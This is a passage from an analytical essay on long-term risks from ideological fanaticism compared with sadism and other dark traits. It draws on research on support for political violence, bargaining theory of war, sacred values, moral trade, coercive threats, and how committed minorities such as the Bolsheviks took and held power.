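| How many victims? | Everyone the creed condemns | As many as he can enjoy | Anyone in his way |
| Would he die for it? | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Could others buy him off? | Rarely | Perhaps, with imitation victims | Often |
| Would he endorse the wish on reflection? | Usually | Sometimes | Often |
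| Would he still want it after total victory? | Yes, if punishment was the aim | Yes | Less, if he feels safe |

Althaus and his co-authors think fanatics are more likely to have systematic, principled and ambitious wishes, while most malevolent people are relatively self-centered and opportunistic. One reason is that selfish desires are easier to satisfy than moral ones. A selfish person might be content with a galaxy or two, but someone with a moral aim cares what happens in all of them.

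A sadist who wants to watch his victims plausibly wants a limited number of them, because he can pay attention to only so many. If he watched for 16 hours a day and gave each victim one minute, he could watch about 350,000 a year. A fanatic who thinks that 1 percent of humanity deserves endless pain wants about 80 million victims and does not need to see any of them. But a sadist might also enjoy the mere thought of millions in agony, and a narcissist might want a larger hell than anyone else's. Greed can also do enormous harm, as it did in Leopold's Congo, though a greedy ruler has no reason to continue once cruelty stops being profitable.

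The claim that malevolent people are easier to buy off is less convincing. It fits those who want power or money, but Althaus himself has doubted that it fits sadists. He wrote, in the discussion under *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, that altruists would find it much harder to trade with people who value suffering, whether out of sadism or retributivism, than with purely selfish people. Both statements can be true only if most malevolent people are not mainly sadists.

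Still, a sadist who cares only about his own pleasure might accept convincing imitations of victims, even if the imitations felt nothing. A retributive fanatic would refuse them because the guilty would go unpunished. A sadist who insisted on real pain would be about as hard to satisfy as the fanatic.

Althaus and his co-authors also think that many people with dark traits wish they didn't have them, whereas fanatics tend to stand by their hatred. Althaus had noted earlier that some malevolent people endorse their urges and see empathy as weakness, though he did not know how many. However, a fanatic who could bring himself to look at the evidence might be more likely to change than a contented sadist. The fanatic's wish to punish depends on beliefs that may be false, for example that his enemies are guilty or that God wants them to suffer. Learning more would not remove a sadist's pleasure,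 because that pleasure does not depend on such beliefs.

Even total victory might not satisfy a fanatic. Althaus and his co-authors suggest, though they call the idea far-fetched, that members of a victorious movement might keep widening their definition of "enemy" so that they always had someone to punish. A sadist would not need an enemy, but his cruelty would normally end when he died, while an ideology can outlast its first believers.

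### A serial killer, a jihadist and three dictators

Ted Bundy, who confessed to 30 murders committed in the 1970s, had no ideology. He shows that people can be extremely cruel without any moral reason, but his number of victims is weak evidence of the ambitions of malevolent people in general, because he had no army or police force. Dictators such as Saddam Hussein, whom Althaus and Baumann list among malevolent rulers, are a fairer comparison with Hitler or Mao.

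The believer at the other extreme kills out of duty and has no taste for cruelty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites some of the men in *Jihad Rehab*, a documentary about former Guantánamo detainees at a Saudi rehabilitation center. Such people probably exist, but a film is poor evidence of personality, especially when the men on camera have good reason to seem decent.

Willingness to die is better evidence, since a suicide bomber cannot enjoy power afterward. But a bomber who expects to go to paradise may not see his death as much of a sacrifice. The test also works better for followers than for leaders, because leaders usually send other people to die.

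Stalin, Mao and Hitler plausibly belong in both categories. According to Althaus and Baumann, Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and ordered victims' loved ones to watch, and Mao took pleasure in watching people suffer. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer said Hitler loved the film and had it shown again and again. But revenge could explain this as well as sadism could, because a man with no general taste for cruelty might still enjoy the deaths of people who had tried to murder him.

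The evidence also comes partly from questionable sources. Speer had served Hitler for years and had reasons to portray him as a monster. Some of the claims about Mao come from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many China scholars consider one-sided.

Hindsight makes such diagnoses even less reliable. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that they, like journalists and historians, may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. A personality cult may be a sign of narcissism, but it also helps a ruler control a country. It would also be circular to infer a ruler's cruelty from his atrocities and then use that cruelty to explain them, just as it would be with a regime's fanaticism.

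Observers can make the opposite mistake too, because a leader who seems decent may only be good at hiding what he is like. Harry Truman, for example, got the impression that Stalin would stand by his agreements. Power may also change people, in which case Stalin's behavior in 1937 is a poor guide to his personality in 1917. As with fanaticism, the best evidence therefore comes from before a leader took power.

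### Dark traits and support for political violence

Researchers can measure the traits of living people more directly. Wolfowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, pooled results from 127 studies, most of them in Europe and North America. In six samples with 6,462 people, the "dark triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) correlated at 0.20 with willingness to use violence for a cause (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.33), though results varied widely between samples. Psychopathy correlated at 0.19 with support for such violence, but only two samples measured it and the true figure could be zero.

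Attachment to a group or cause predicted willingness to use violence much better:

- Identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with the group: 0.52
- Obsessive passion for a cause: 0.50
- Commitment to a cause: 0.43
- Belief that one's own group is superior: 0.37

These figures support the fanaticism explanation, but the comparison is a little unfair. Someone who says that a cause controls his life has already revealed a good deal about what he might do for it, whereas a narcissism questionnaire may not include any questions about politics. The figure for identity fusion also comes from only 650 people.

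Even a weak correlation can matter at the extremes. If dark traits and willingness to use violence follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.20, someone in the top 1 percent for dark traits has about a 3.4 percent chance of being in the top 1 percent for willingness, more than three times the average. With a correlation of 0.52, the chance would be about 14 percent.

*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the 12 strongest predictors from the earlier review against one another. The study surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries and 80 jihadists imprisoned in Spain. Obsessive passion and a habit of explaining away the wrongness of violence remained good predictors in both groups. Perceived discrimination also remained a good predictor in the general population, but the evidence among the prisoners was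 weaker. Dark traits were not among the 12, so the study does not show whether including them would have improved the predictions.

Sadism may matter more than the dark triad figures suggest. Marija Čolić and Janko Međedović surveyed 540 adults and found that sadism was the most important dark trait for predicting both support for ideological violence and a tendency to excuse violence on divine grounds. But people who highly valued loyalty, authority and purity were also more likely to hold these views. Petrova (2026), in *Psychologists identify the dark traits behind an extremist mindset*, notes that the participants were disproportionately young, educated and female. The study also did not follow them over time, so it cannot show whether sadism leads people to extreme views.

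*What predicts the Militant Extremist Mindset?*, a systematic review by Zara Janjua, suggested instead that narcissism may be the most influential dark trait. Janjua reviewed research on the dark triad, which leaves out sadism, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems.

On present evidence, devotion to a cause predicts willingness to use violence better than dark traits do. But these studies are about potential followers. One cruel leader is enough to make a movement dangerous, and that leader may be very different from the average member.

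### How leaders and movements make each other worse

Althaus and Baumann think dark traits and extremism are linked mostly because malevolent people adopt dangerous ideologies. Their reason is that personality is harder to change than belief. An ideology can let cruel people keep a clear conscience by telling themselves that their victims deserve it. It can also give them millions of followers who are too devoted to see what they are like. Revolutions help such people rise, because anyone who hesitates to betray or murder a rival is at a disadvantage.

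Once in power, a leader can make an ideology harsher. Stalin, Mao and Kim Il Sung each developed their own version of Marxism. Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. Khrushchev is the stronger example because he helped carry out Stalin's purges in the 1930s but behaved very differently after Stalin died. However, Stalin had destroyed most of the opposition by then, and the party's beliefs may have softened, so the leader's personality may not explain the whole difference.

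If a cruel leader and a fanatical movement are far more dangerous together than apart, it makes little sense to ask what share of the harm each caused. Suppose a cruel man with no movement would kill 100 people, a fanatical movement with a mild leader would kill 100,000, and the two together would kill 10 million. Removing either would prevent at least 99 percent of the deaths.

Advanced AI could make cruel rulers less dependent on fanatical followers. A ruler with an obedient AI would no longer need believers to do his work, or a doctrine to keep them loyal. Fanaticism could still shape what the ruler himself wanted. But we may overestimate how much future cruelty will depend on ideology if we judge by history.

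### Telling the two explanations apart

A change of leader can help test whether personality or creed is the main cause of cruelty. When a malevolent ruler dies and successors of ordinary character keep his creed, cruelty should fall if personality is the main cause and continue if the creed is. Khrushchev's case supports the personality explanation, but a proper test would need many successions, including some in which a crueler leader took over.

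The treatment of innocent people would also help distinguish sincere retributivists from sadists, since only the retributivist has a reason to release a prisoner who turns out to be innocent. In 1937 Stalin's secret police had regional quotas for arrests and shootings, which are hard to reconcile with a wish to punish only the guilty. The quotas are not good evidence of sadism either, since a ruler who only wanted to remove possible threats might have set them too.

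The survey about creating a hell could provide a more direct test because it measured both sadism and fanatical attitudes, each of which correlated modestly with wanting a hell. If, among people with low sadism scores, those with fanatical attitudes wanted a hell more often than the rest, fanaticism would be more than a respectable excuse for cruelty.

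## Why fanatics may refuse compromise

Someone who wants his enemies to suffer might still agree to spare them if offered enough in return. According to the refusal premise, fanatics turn such offers down. Research on war helps test this premise because it explains why enemies sometimes fail to reach a deal that would leave both better off.

### Why a deal usually beats a war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two sides that could foresee how it would end would both gain by agreeing on a similar outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) presents a simple model of this. Two sides, A and B, want to divide a good worth 1, such as a piece of land. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, B wins all of it otherwise, and each side loses *c* whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *c* to B. Any share for A between *p*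 − *c* and *p* + *c* is better for both sides than war.

Suppose the two sides are equally strong (*p* = 0.5) and each would lose a tenth of the good's value by fighting (*c* = 0.1). Each can expect 0.4 from war, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war.

Losses from war matter only relative to how much each side values the land. If A cared ten times as much about the land, its relative losses would shrink to 0.01 and it would insist on at least 0.49. A deal between 0.49 and 0.6 would still be possible. Strong feelings alone make bargaining harder but do not rule it out.

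### Overconfidence and enthusiasm for war

Overconfidence can mean that no deal is acceptable to both sides. Suppose the real odds are still even, but A believes God is on its side and puts its chance of winning at 0.8. A now expects 0.7 from war and demands at least that much, while B, which judges the odds correctly, will concede at most 0.6. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of ISIS, which had a budget of about $2 billion in 2014 and fought a coalition backed by the United States, whose military spends hundreds of billions.

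Leaders who are not fanatics make the same mistake. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning. According to Fearon, Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake because the Russians had no reason to believe mere boasts, and proof might have revealed Japan's plan of attack.

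Fanatics may differ from other combatants mainly in how long they misjudge their enemy. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, quotes Fearon's observation that each side in a civil war usually learns within a few years how strong and determined the other is. A believer who treats every defeat as a test of faith may learn this more slowly. Imperial Japan, whose ideology arguably made surrender an unthinkable disgrace, fought on after losing its navy, its air force and the city of Hiroshima. But even this taboo had a limit, since Japan surrendered after the second atomic bomb.

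Some fanatics may also want to fight. Fearon's model assumes that both sides lose something by fighting, and he sets aside states that enjoy it. But tens of thousands of people from more than eighty countries traveled to Syria to join ISIS, and someone who expects to reach paradise by dying in battle may see war as an opportunity. If A counted the fighting itself as a gain of 0.15, war would be worth 0.65 to A, and B would still concede no more than 0.6. No bargain could then prevent the war, even if the two sides agreed about the odds and trusted each other completely. This motive is probably more common among volunteers than among the leaders who decide whether to negotiate.

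### Goods that nobody can split

Bargaining can also fail because the disputed good cannot be divided. If A and B both claim a throne, A must get either 1 or 0, and both fall outside the range of 0.4 to 0.6 in which each side prefers a deal to fighting. The side that would get nothing prefers to fight for an expected 0.4. Althaus and his co-authors cite the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, the third holiest site in Islam, which stands on the holiest site in Judaism.

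Fearon doubted that indivisible issues explain many wars. Rivals can usually compensate each other with money, link the dispute to another one or take turns. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting over them. In 1870, a dispute over the Spanish throne led to war between France and Prussia. The rival princes could in principle have alternated as king, but this would have broken so many conventions that presumably nobody suggested it.

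Powell took the argument further by considering a coin toss for the throne. The toss would be worth 0.5 to both A and B, more than the 0.4 each can expect from war. But the loser would then have nothing, and could still start a war worth 0.4 to him. Powell concluded that indivisibility is a commitment problem, because there is a deal both sides prefer to war, but they cannot trust each other to keep it.

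This conclusion fits fanatics less well, because Powell assumes that each side cares only about its chances of getting the good and the losses from fighting. A believer may feel that tossing a coin for a holy place is itself a desecration. If the shame of agreeing to the toss were worse for him than a loss of 0.1, he would rather fight, even if some outside power could enforce the result. The obstacle would then be his taboo on bargaining. Powell cites two political scientists on how such taboos can develop over time. Goddard thinks territory comes to seem indivisible because of how each side justifies its claim, and Hassner thinks this happens as a dispute drags on.

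### Threats and promises

Commitment problems also arise when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose A's real chance of winning will soon rise from 0.5 to 0.8. A could then insist on at least 0.7, leaving B with 0.3 at most, so B does better to fight now for 0.4. A could promise never to ask for more than half, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

Concessions can also shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to demand more, and their refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

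Althaus and his co-authors suspect that fanaticism makes such distrust worse, because people believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises. For example, a man's hatred of someone he considers evil makes his threat to kill that person believable and his promise to protect them doubtful. The idea is plausible, but they support it with historical examples rather than a direct test.

Fanatics can also undermine other people's promises. Islamist militants killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981 for compromising with Israel, and Yigal Amir killed the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 for compromising with the Palestinians. A leader who fears such killers may not sign an agreement, and his opponents may doubt that it would outlive him. However, Egypt's peace with Israel survived Sadat's death.

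### Deals that fanatics have made

Fanatical powers evidently do not treat every compromise as a betrayal. In August 1939 Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact, although each regarded the other as a mortal ideological enemy. They divided Poland and cooperated for almost two years, until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941.

But the pact was easy to accept because both regimes gained territory from other nations and neither had to give up anything it held sacred. The invasion also supports the view that fanatics' promises are unreliable, as does Hitler's earlier breach of the 1938 Munich agreement, which Britain and France had hoped would satisfy him.

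In Hitler's case, it was Britain that eventually refused to make further concessions. Powell points out that in most bargaining models, a state that knows exactly what its rival wants will prefer to concede enough to satisfy it, because a deal avoids the losses of war. But the British became less willing to satisfy Hitler as they learned more about his aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he could not see "any way of accommodating him". Bargaining with a fanatic can therefore fail because his demands are intolerable, even if he would accept a deal that met them.

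### Money, apologies and sacred values

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for any amount of money or other ordinary goods. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people react when someone proposes such a trade. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

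All the participants opposed the compromises the researchers described. The researchers classed participants as "moral absolutists" if they also rejected any trade over the issue, however much their people would gain. Among the settlers, 46 percent were absolutists about giving up land. Among the students, 54 percent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to Israel.

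Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the versions were:

- Basic: Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank and would not take in any refugees.
- Material: the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- Symbolic: instead of the payment, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

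The symbolic concession had no practical value, because Israel would not be taking in refugees anyway.

Material offers made the other participants less hostile, but they made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among absolutist settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for a violent response by three-quarters, and among absolutist refugees, they roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would work, so greater confidence does not explain the change. In a piece for Library of Social Science (2018), Atran writes that material offers could also backfire in his and his colleagues' research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

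These experiments support the refusal premise in part, since people who hold something sacred may be impossible to buy off, and trying can make them more violent. But the experiments also weaken it, because these people still respond to what the other side does, and an inexpensive gesture may achieve what a large payment could not. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, said in an interview that if Israel apologized for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, "then we can talk about negotiating" over the right of return. *Reframing Sacred Values*, by Atran and Axelrod, draws on surveys and on interviews with leaders to suggest ways around such barriers.

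The hopeful result has limits. The deals were hypothetical, and people who are less angry about a deal may still reject it. The students were probably the closest to fanatics in the study, because many supported militant groups. Symbolic concessions made the absolutists among them less angry, but the researchers report lower support for violence only among settlers and refugees.

People can hold something sacred without being fanatics. Most parents, for example, would be outraged by an offer to buy their child. Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge that people can hold human rights sacred, but they consider this much less dangerous, because others can respect human rights and still live in many different ways. A long list of religious rules leaves other people far less freedom.

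Someone who wants to punish his enemies might accept a symbolic concession, such as a public confession of guilt, but probably not if he thinks they are incapable of remorse.

### Trading between moral views

Bargains of this kind could matter even more in the far future, when groups with very different values might control large parts of the universe. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) examines how people can benefit from their moral disagreements. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and each thinks the world is better as a result. Even direct opponents can trade. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another plans to give the same amount to a campaign against it, their gifts roughly cancel out, so both might prefer to give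 the money to Oxfam.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that the most likely way to reach a very good future is for some people to converge on sound moral views and then trade or compromise with others. The gains from trade are largest between values they call "resource-compatible", meaning that the same resources can serve both. For example, one group might care only about happiness and another mainly about wisdom. If they divided the universe equally, each would get half of what it could achieve with everything, but if they built a shared society that was 90 percent as happy and 90 percent as wise as possible, each would get 90 percent.

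Sharing resources with other groups often cannot satisfy fanatics' values. Nazism required the elimination of the Jews, so no society could have satisfied both Nazis and Jews. Althaus and his co-authors also call many fanatics' preferences "fussy", because these fanatics condemn most of what other people value, including much art, music and sexual freedom.

Groups with incompatible values can still make some trades. Suppose that a fanatical power would give up one galaxy to torment its prisoners, and that everyone else together would give up ten to prevent it. If the others offered between one and ten galaxies to spare the prisoners, both sides would be better off with the deal. The fanatics would refuse only if no number of galaxies was enough or if they saw the offer as a bribe. People with sacred values may well react this way, as the peace-deal experiments suggest.

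Weaker evidence comes from a survey of about 4,300 Americans in *Who’s Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025). Pelc asked them about trades in which Democrats and Republicans, or opponents and supporters of abortion rights, would each give money meant for their own cause to a neutral one. Large majorities were open to such trades. The main practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort with putting a price on beliefs. People with stronger views and more religious people were less willing to trade, as one would expect if fanatics resist moral trade, though most Americans with strong political views are not fanatics.

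Trust is also the main practical obstacle in Ord's account. Victoria has to believe that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he would have kept eating it without the deal. Ord notes that strict morals can help, because other people can rely on someone who thinks it is always wrong to lie or break a promise. A fanatic whose religion forbade breaking oaths, even to unbelievers, might be a dependable partner. But fanaticism involves a willingness to use any means, including milder ones such as lying to an enemy.

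Compromise also requires knowing what someone would otherwise have done, and people may lie about that. If people will pay a fanatic not to torment prisoners, others have a reason to pretend that they want to torment prisoners too. Althaus and his co-authors cite a warning by MacAskill and Robert Wiblin that some might even make themselves genuinely value suffering to get a better deal.

### Suffering from threats that people carry out

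A threat can cause vast suffering even if nobody wants anyone to suffer. Someone who knows that others care about suffering can threaten to create it unless they give him what he wants. If they refuse, he may carry out the threat so that people will believe his next one. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise notes that an AI system could cause an s-risk without having suffering as a goal, if creating it served its other goals. Althaus and his co-authors count threats that arise from conflict as another main source of deliberate s-risks, citing a 2020 research agenda by Jesse Clifton.

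A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will prevent the harm. Suppose a gangster threatens to cause suffering that would be a loss of 10 to the target, while giving in would be a loss of 3. He has a 90 percent chance of carrying out the threat if the target refuses, and he never carries it out if the target gives in. Refusing has an expected loss of 9, so the target gives in and the threatened suffering doesn't happen.

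Now suppose the threat comes from a fanatic. The target again sees a 90 percent chance of harm if it refuses, but it also sees a 70 percent chance that he will carry out the threat even if it gives in. Giving in has an expected loss of 3 + 7 = 10, compared with 9 for refusing, so the target refuses and the suffering probably follows. This can happen even if the fanatic fully intended to keep his promise, because the target doesn't believe him.

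Threats can also fail because the target mistakes a serious threat for a bluff, or refuses on principle to give in so as not to encourage more threats. Each side might also try to gain an advantage by committing first. If A vows never to accept a share below 0.7 and B vows never to concede more than 0.4, they will fight, though both would have preferred an equal split. Althaus and his co-authors are unsure whether fanaticism makes such races to commit more dangerous. A fanatic known to be immovable might prevent a war, because his opponent would see no point in holding out for more.

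Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if nobody prevents threats, the future could lose much of its value or "even end up worse than nothing". Fanatics could therefore be dangerous even if few of them want endless punishment. But a ruler or AI system with no ideology could make the same threats, perhaps more successfully, since its victims might trust it to stop once they met its demands. Fanatics add to this danger mainly if their victims think that giving in will not save them.

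## How committed minorities seize and hold power

Fanatics need power to carry out their aims, and they are usually a minority. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that they might win power anyway because they are more willing than most people to stage coups and revolutions, they coordinate well around a shared purpose, and some are ready to die. Economists and political scientists have studied how such devotion leads to power, and several think that belief matters less than it seems to.

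### Why strict groups are strong

Any group that depends on its members' efforts has trouble with free riders, who enjoy the benefits and leave the work to others. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strange and burdensome rules can solve this problem, even if the members are perfectly rational.

In a hypothetical congregation of ten, a member who works for the group bears a cost of 3 and produces a benefit of 1 for each of the ten, including himself. If everyone works, each gains 10 − 3 = 7. But a member who stops while the other nine continue gains 9, so everyone is tempted to stop. If they all do, nobody gains anything.

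Now suppose the congregation makes its members wear odd clothes and avoid outsiders. This reduces a hard-working member's gain by only 1, because he spends most of his time with the group anyway. It reduces an idler's gain by 10, because it ruins his life outside. If everyone works, each gains 10 − 3 − 1 = 6, whereas an idler among nine workers gets 9 − 10 = −1. Idlers stay away, and anyone inside does better by working. The rules produce nothing useful, but the members are much better off than in a group where nobody works. If the rules reduced hard workers' gains by more than 7, they would leave too.

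*Cooperation through unproductive costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants divided money between themselves and a group fund that multiplied contributions. They could also choose their group, and in the costliest groups every dollar they kept was worth only 55 cents. More than half of the people whom the researchers had identified as cooperators chose to sacrifice some of their private money in this way, while non-cooperators overwhelmingly refused. Members gave about 85 percent of their money to the fund in the costliest groups, 35 percent in moderately costly ones and 15 percent in the least costly. Some of this difference is to be expected, because keeping money paid less in the costlier groups. Since the participants shared no creed, the experiment shows that sacrifice can strengthen a group even without shared beliefs.

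Eli Berman applied the model to violent groups in *Hamas, Taliban and the Jewish Underground* (2003). Disloyalty is unusually dangerous to a militia, because one member who sells a plan to the police can get the rest killed. Berman argued that demanding sacrifices from members helps radical religious groups prevent it. Even apparently pointless violence can serve this purpose, because a man who has committed an atrocity has little hope of a normal life elsewhere. Berman and Laitin report in *Religion, Terrorism, and Public Goods* that data on the death tolls of terrorist attacks support this explanation.

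The theory supports the premise about power more than the idea that the groups it describes are fanatical. Iannaccone and Berman's *Religious extremism* challenges explanations that emphasize militant theology. Strictness makes a group better at pursuing its aims, whatever they are. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, are strict and peaceful, while prison gangs are strict and violent without any theology.

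### Extreme rebels in civil wars

Salafi jihadists want to establish a caliphate across national borders by force, a goal most Muslims do not support. Yet by 2016 their groups were 70 percent of the major militant organizations in Syria, half of those in Somalia and 35 percent of those in Iraq. In *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (2017) argues that an extreme ideology can help a rebel group even when the population is moderate.

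Rebel leaders must persuade people to risk their lives for a victory that everyone on their side will share. A religious group can promise its fighters paradise, which costs nothing and leaves more money for weapons. Harsh demands also discourage recruits who might desert or change sides. Salafi jihadists must renounce friends and relatives who reject the creed, and Jabhat al-Nusra, a Syrian group linked to al-Qaeda, tested new recruits by sending them straight to the front line.

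Leaders have to prove themselves too, since any rebel can promise honest government. Osama bin Laden accepted strict limits on how he lived, which set him apart from many of his competitors. Civilians who have suffered under corrupt rulers may find such a leader easier to believe, and they may also back his group because its devoted fighters win battles. Walter expects these advantages to matter most where many rebel groups compete, civilians know little about them, and institutions are too weak to restrain whoever wins.

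Some of Walter's own evidence fits the theory poorly. Walter mentions in a footnote that Ahrar al-Sham, a Syrian group that moved between Salafism and more moderate positions, was thought to be stronger than either ISIS or Jabhat al-Nusra. Walter also acknowledges that money from the Gulf and brutality may explain part of the jihadists' success. Krcmaric (2018), in *Article Review 95*, doubts that extremism was an advantage overall, because the ideology that attracted recruits to ISIS and al-Qaeda also provoked American drone strikes that decimated them.

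Walter measures extremism by how far a group's ideology is from majority opinion. In *Extremism and Terrorism*, Joyce and Fortna find that much of this research is circular because scholars call groups extremist for doing extreme things. Walter's definition avoids that problem, but it doesn't measure certainty or hatred. Walter argues that leaders may adopt an extreme ideology without believing it. The first leaders of ISIS included former members of Saddam Hussein's secular regime, and many of its foot soldiers knew little about Salafi doctrine.

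A movement could therefore win because of its ideology even if its leaders do not want what it promises. They might have to carry it out anyway, since Walter points out that true believers can punish leaders who break their word.

### A quarter of the group

A committed minority might also change what everyone else treats as normal. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't, so each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used the same alternative name, whatever their partners did.

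This minority failed in the five groups where it made up 21 percent or less of the members. On average, only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25 to 31 percent, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

Politics differs from this game in important ways. Nobody in the experiment cared which name won, and nobody was committed to defending the old one. A political minority usually faces people who would lose their property, faith or freedom if it succeeded, and who may be just as stubborn. The participants also changed only what they typed, not their beliefs. Centola and colleagues say that 25 percent is not a universal threshold. The experiment is a better guide to customs that people follow mainly because others do, such as how they greet one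 another or which opinions they voice in public.

### Regimes born in revolution

A group that seizes power must also hold it, and most dictatorships do not last very long. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, looked at 355 autocracies since 1900. They classed 20 as revolutionary, meaning that a mass movement had violently overthrown the old state and tried to remake society. Of these, 71 percent lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of the others. Revolutionary origins were still associated with long survival after they controlled for wealth, economic growth, oil and regime type.

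If the risk of collapse were the same every year, these figures would mean an annual risk of about 1.1 percent for revolutionary regimes and 5.4 percent for the rest. At those rates, 32 percent of revolutionary regimes would last a century, compared with 0.4 percent of the others. Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) had already found the same pattern in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II* gives their averages as nearly 40 years in power for revolutionary autocracies and 15 for others.

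Levitsky and Way think fanatical recklessness partly explains why revolutionary regimes last. New revolutionary governments are weak, and a cautious ruler would look for allies, but these governments seize property, attack religion or try to export the revolution, and so provoke a war at home or abroad. If they survive, the shared danger discourages leaders from breaking away, the regime has a new army and police run by its own people, and rival organizations are gone. In Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way says Lenin, Stalin and Mao "basically lashed out at the entire capitalist world" and that the resulting struggle made their regimes last.

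Many regimes that take such risks lose power. Foreign armies overthrew the Khmer Rouge government after less than four years and the first Taliban government after five. Regimes that survive a war may also have been strong already, rather than strengthened by it.

In 2023, a reviewer of *Revolution and Dictatorship*, the book that presents this theory, raised a different doubt, which was that communist rule may explain some of the durability that Levitsky and Way attribute to revolution. Only six of the 20 regimes developed a united leadership, a loyal army and a society without rivals, and at least five of those six were communist. Levitsky and Way left out nine other communist governments that they judged to be under foreign control. Six of the nine, all in Eastern Europe, had not come from revolutions, yet the reviewer thinks that most of these six had the same three strengths. Levitsky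 and Way's definition also excludes Nazi Germany, which lasted only 12 years, because Hitler took office legally and with the help of state officials.

A long-lived regime may not keep its founders' aims. The Chinese Communist Party still governs China but has abandoned much of Mao's program.

### The Bolsheviks, 1917 to 1921

The Bolsheviks were a small Marxist party when the Russian monarchy fell in February 1917, and they did not bring it down. Two and a half years of disastrous war had exhausted the country. Strikes and bread protests broke out in Petrograd, the capital, and the soldiers sent to suppress them mutinied. Lenin was in Switzerland. State collapse and war almost completely explain this stage of the revolution, and Levitsky and Way report a near-consensus among scholars that revolutions happen only where the state is already weak.

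A Provisional Government took over, joined by the other main socialist parties, and kept Russia in the war. Lenin returned in April and insisted, against the doubts of many in his own party, that the Bolsheviks should give it no support. His refusal to compromise helped the party as the war went on, because the Bolsheviks were the best-known party that shared none of the blame. They promised peace, land and bread, which millions of people who were not fanatics wanted. In August, General Kornilov sent troops towards Petrograd, and the government had to rely on armed workers, many of them Bolsheviks, to stop him. By September the party had majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, the councils of workers and soldiers.

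Commitment mattered most in October. Two party leaders, Zinoviev and Kamenev, opposed an armed uprising, and without Lenin's pressure the Bolsheviks might have waited or shared power. But the uprising succeeded easily because hardly any soldiers would fight for the government. Levitsky and Way quote George Pettee's description of victorious revolutionaries as "fearful children, exploring an empty house", and note that the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside the big cities.

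In the election for a Constituent Assembly that November, the Bolsheviks won about 24 percent of the vote, well behind the Socialist Revolutionaries, who had wide support among peasants. (The figure's closeness to Centola's threshold is a coincidence.) In January 1918 the Bolsheviks closed the assembly after a single sitting. A party less certain of being right might not have done this, so their willingness to use any means explains a good deal about how they kept power.

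Two months later the Bolsheviks made peace with Germany by giving up vast western territories. Many of them wanted to keep fighting for world revolution, but Lenin overruled them. The regime probably survived because Lenin accepted a humiliating compromise, which a pure fanatic would have been unlikely to do.

Other policies, such as abolishing private property and refusing to pay Russia's foreign debts, provoked enemies, and the Bolsheviks soon faced White armies backed by Britain, France, Japan and the United States. In the civil war they held the center of the country, with its railways, arms factories and large population. The White generals were scattered around the edges, coordinated badly, and alarmed peasants who feared that the old landlords would return. Leon Trotsky built a Red Army of millions, but most of its soldiers were conscripts, and he staffed it with tens of thousands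 of former tsarist officers supervised by political commissars. Devoted communists were a small part of this army, but they held it together.

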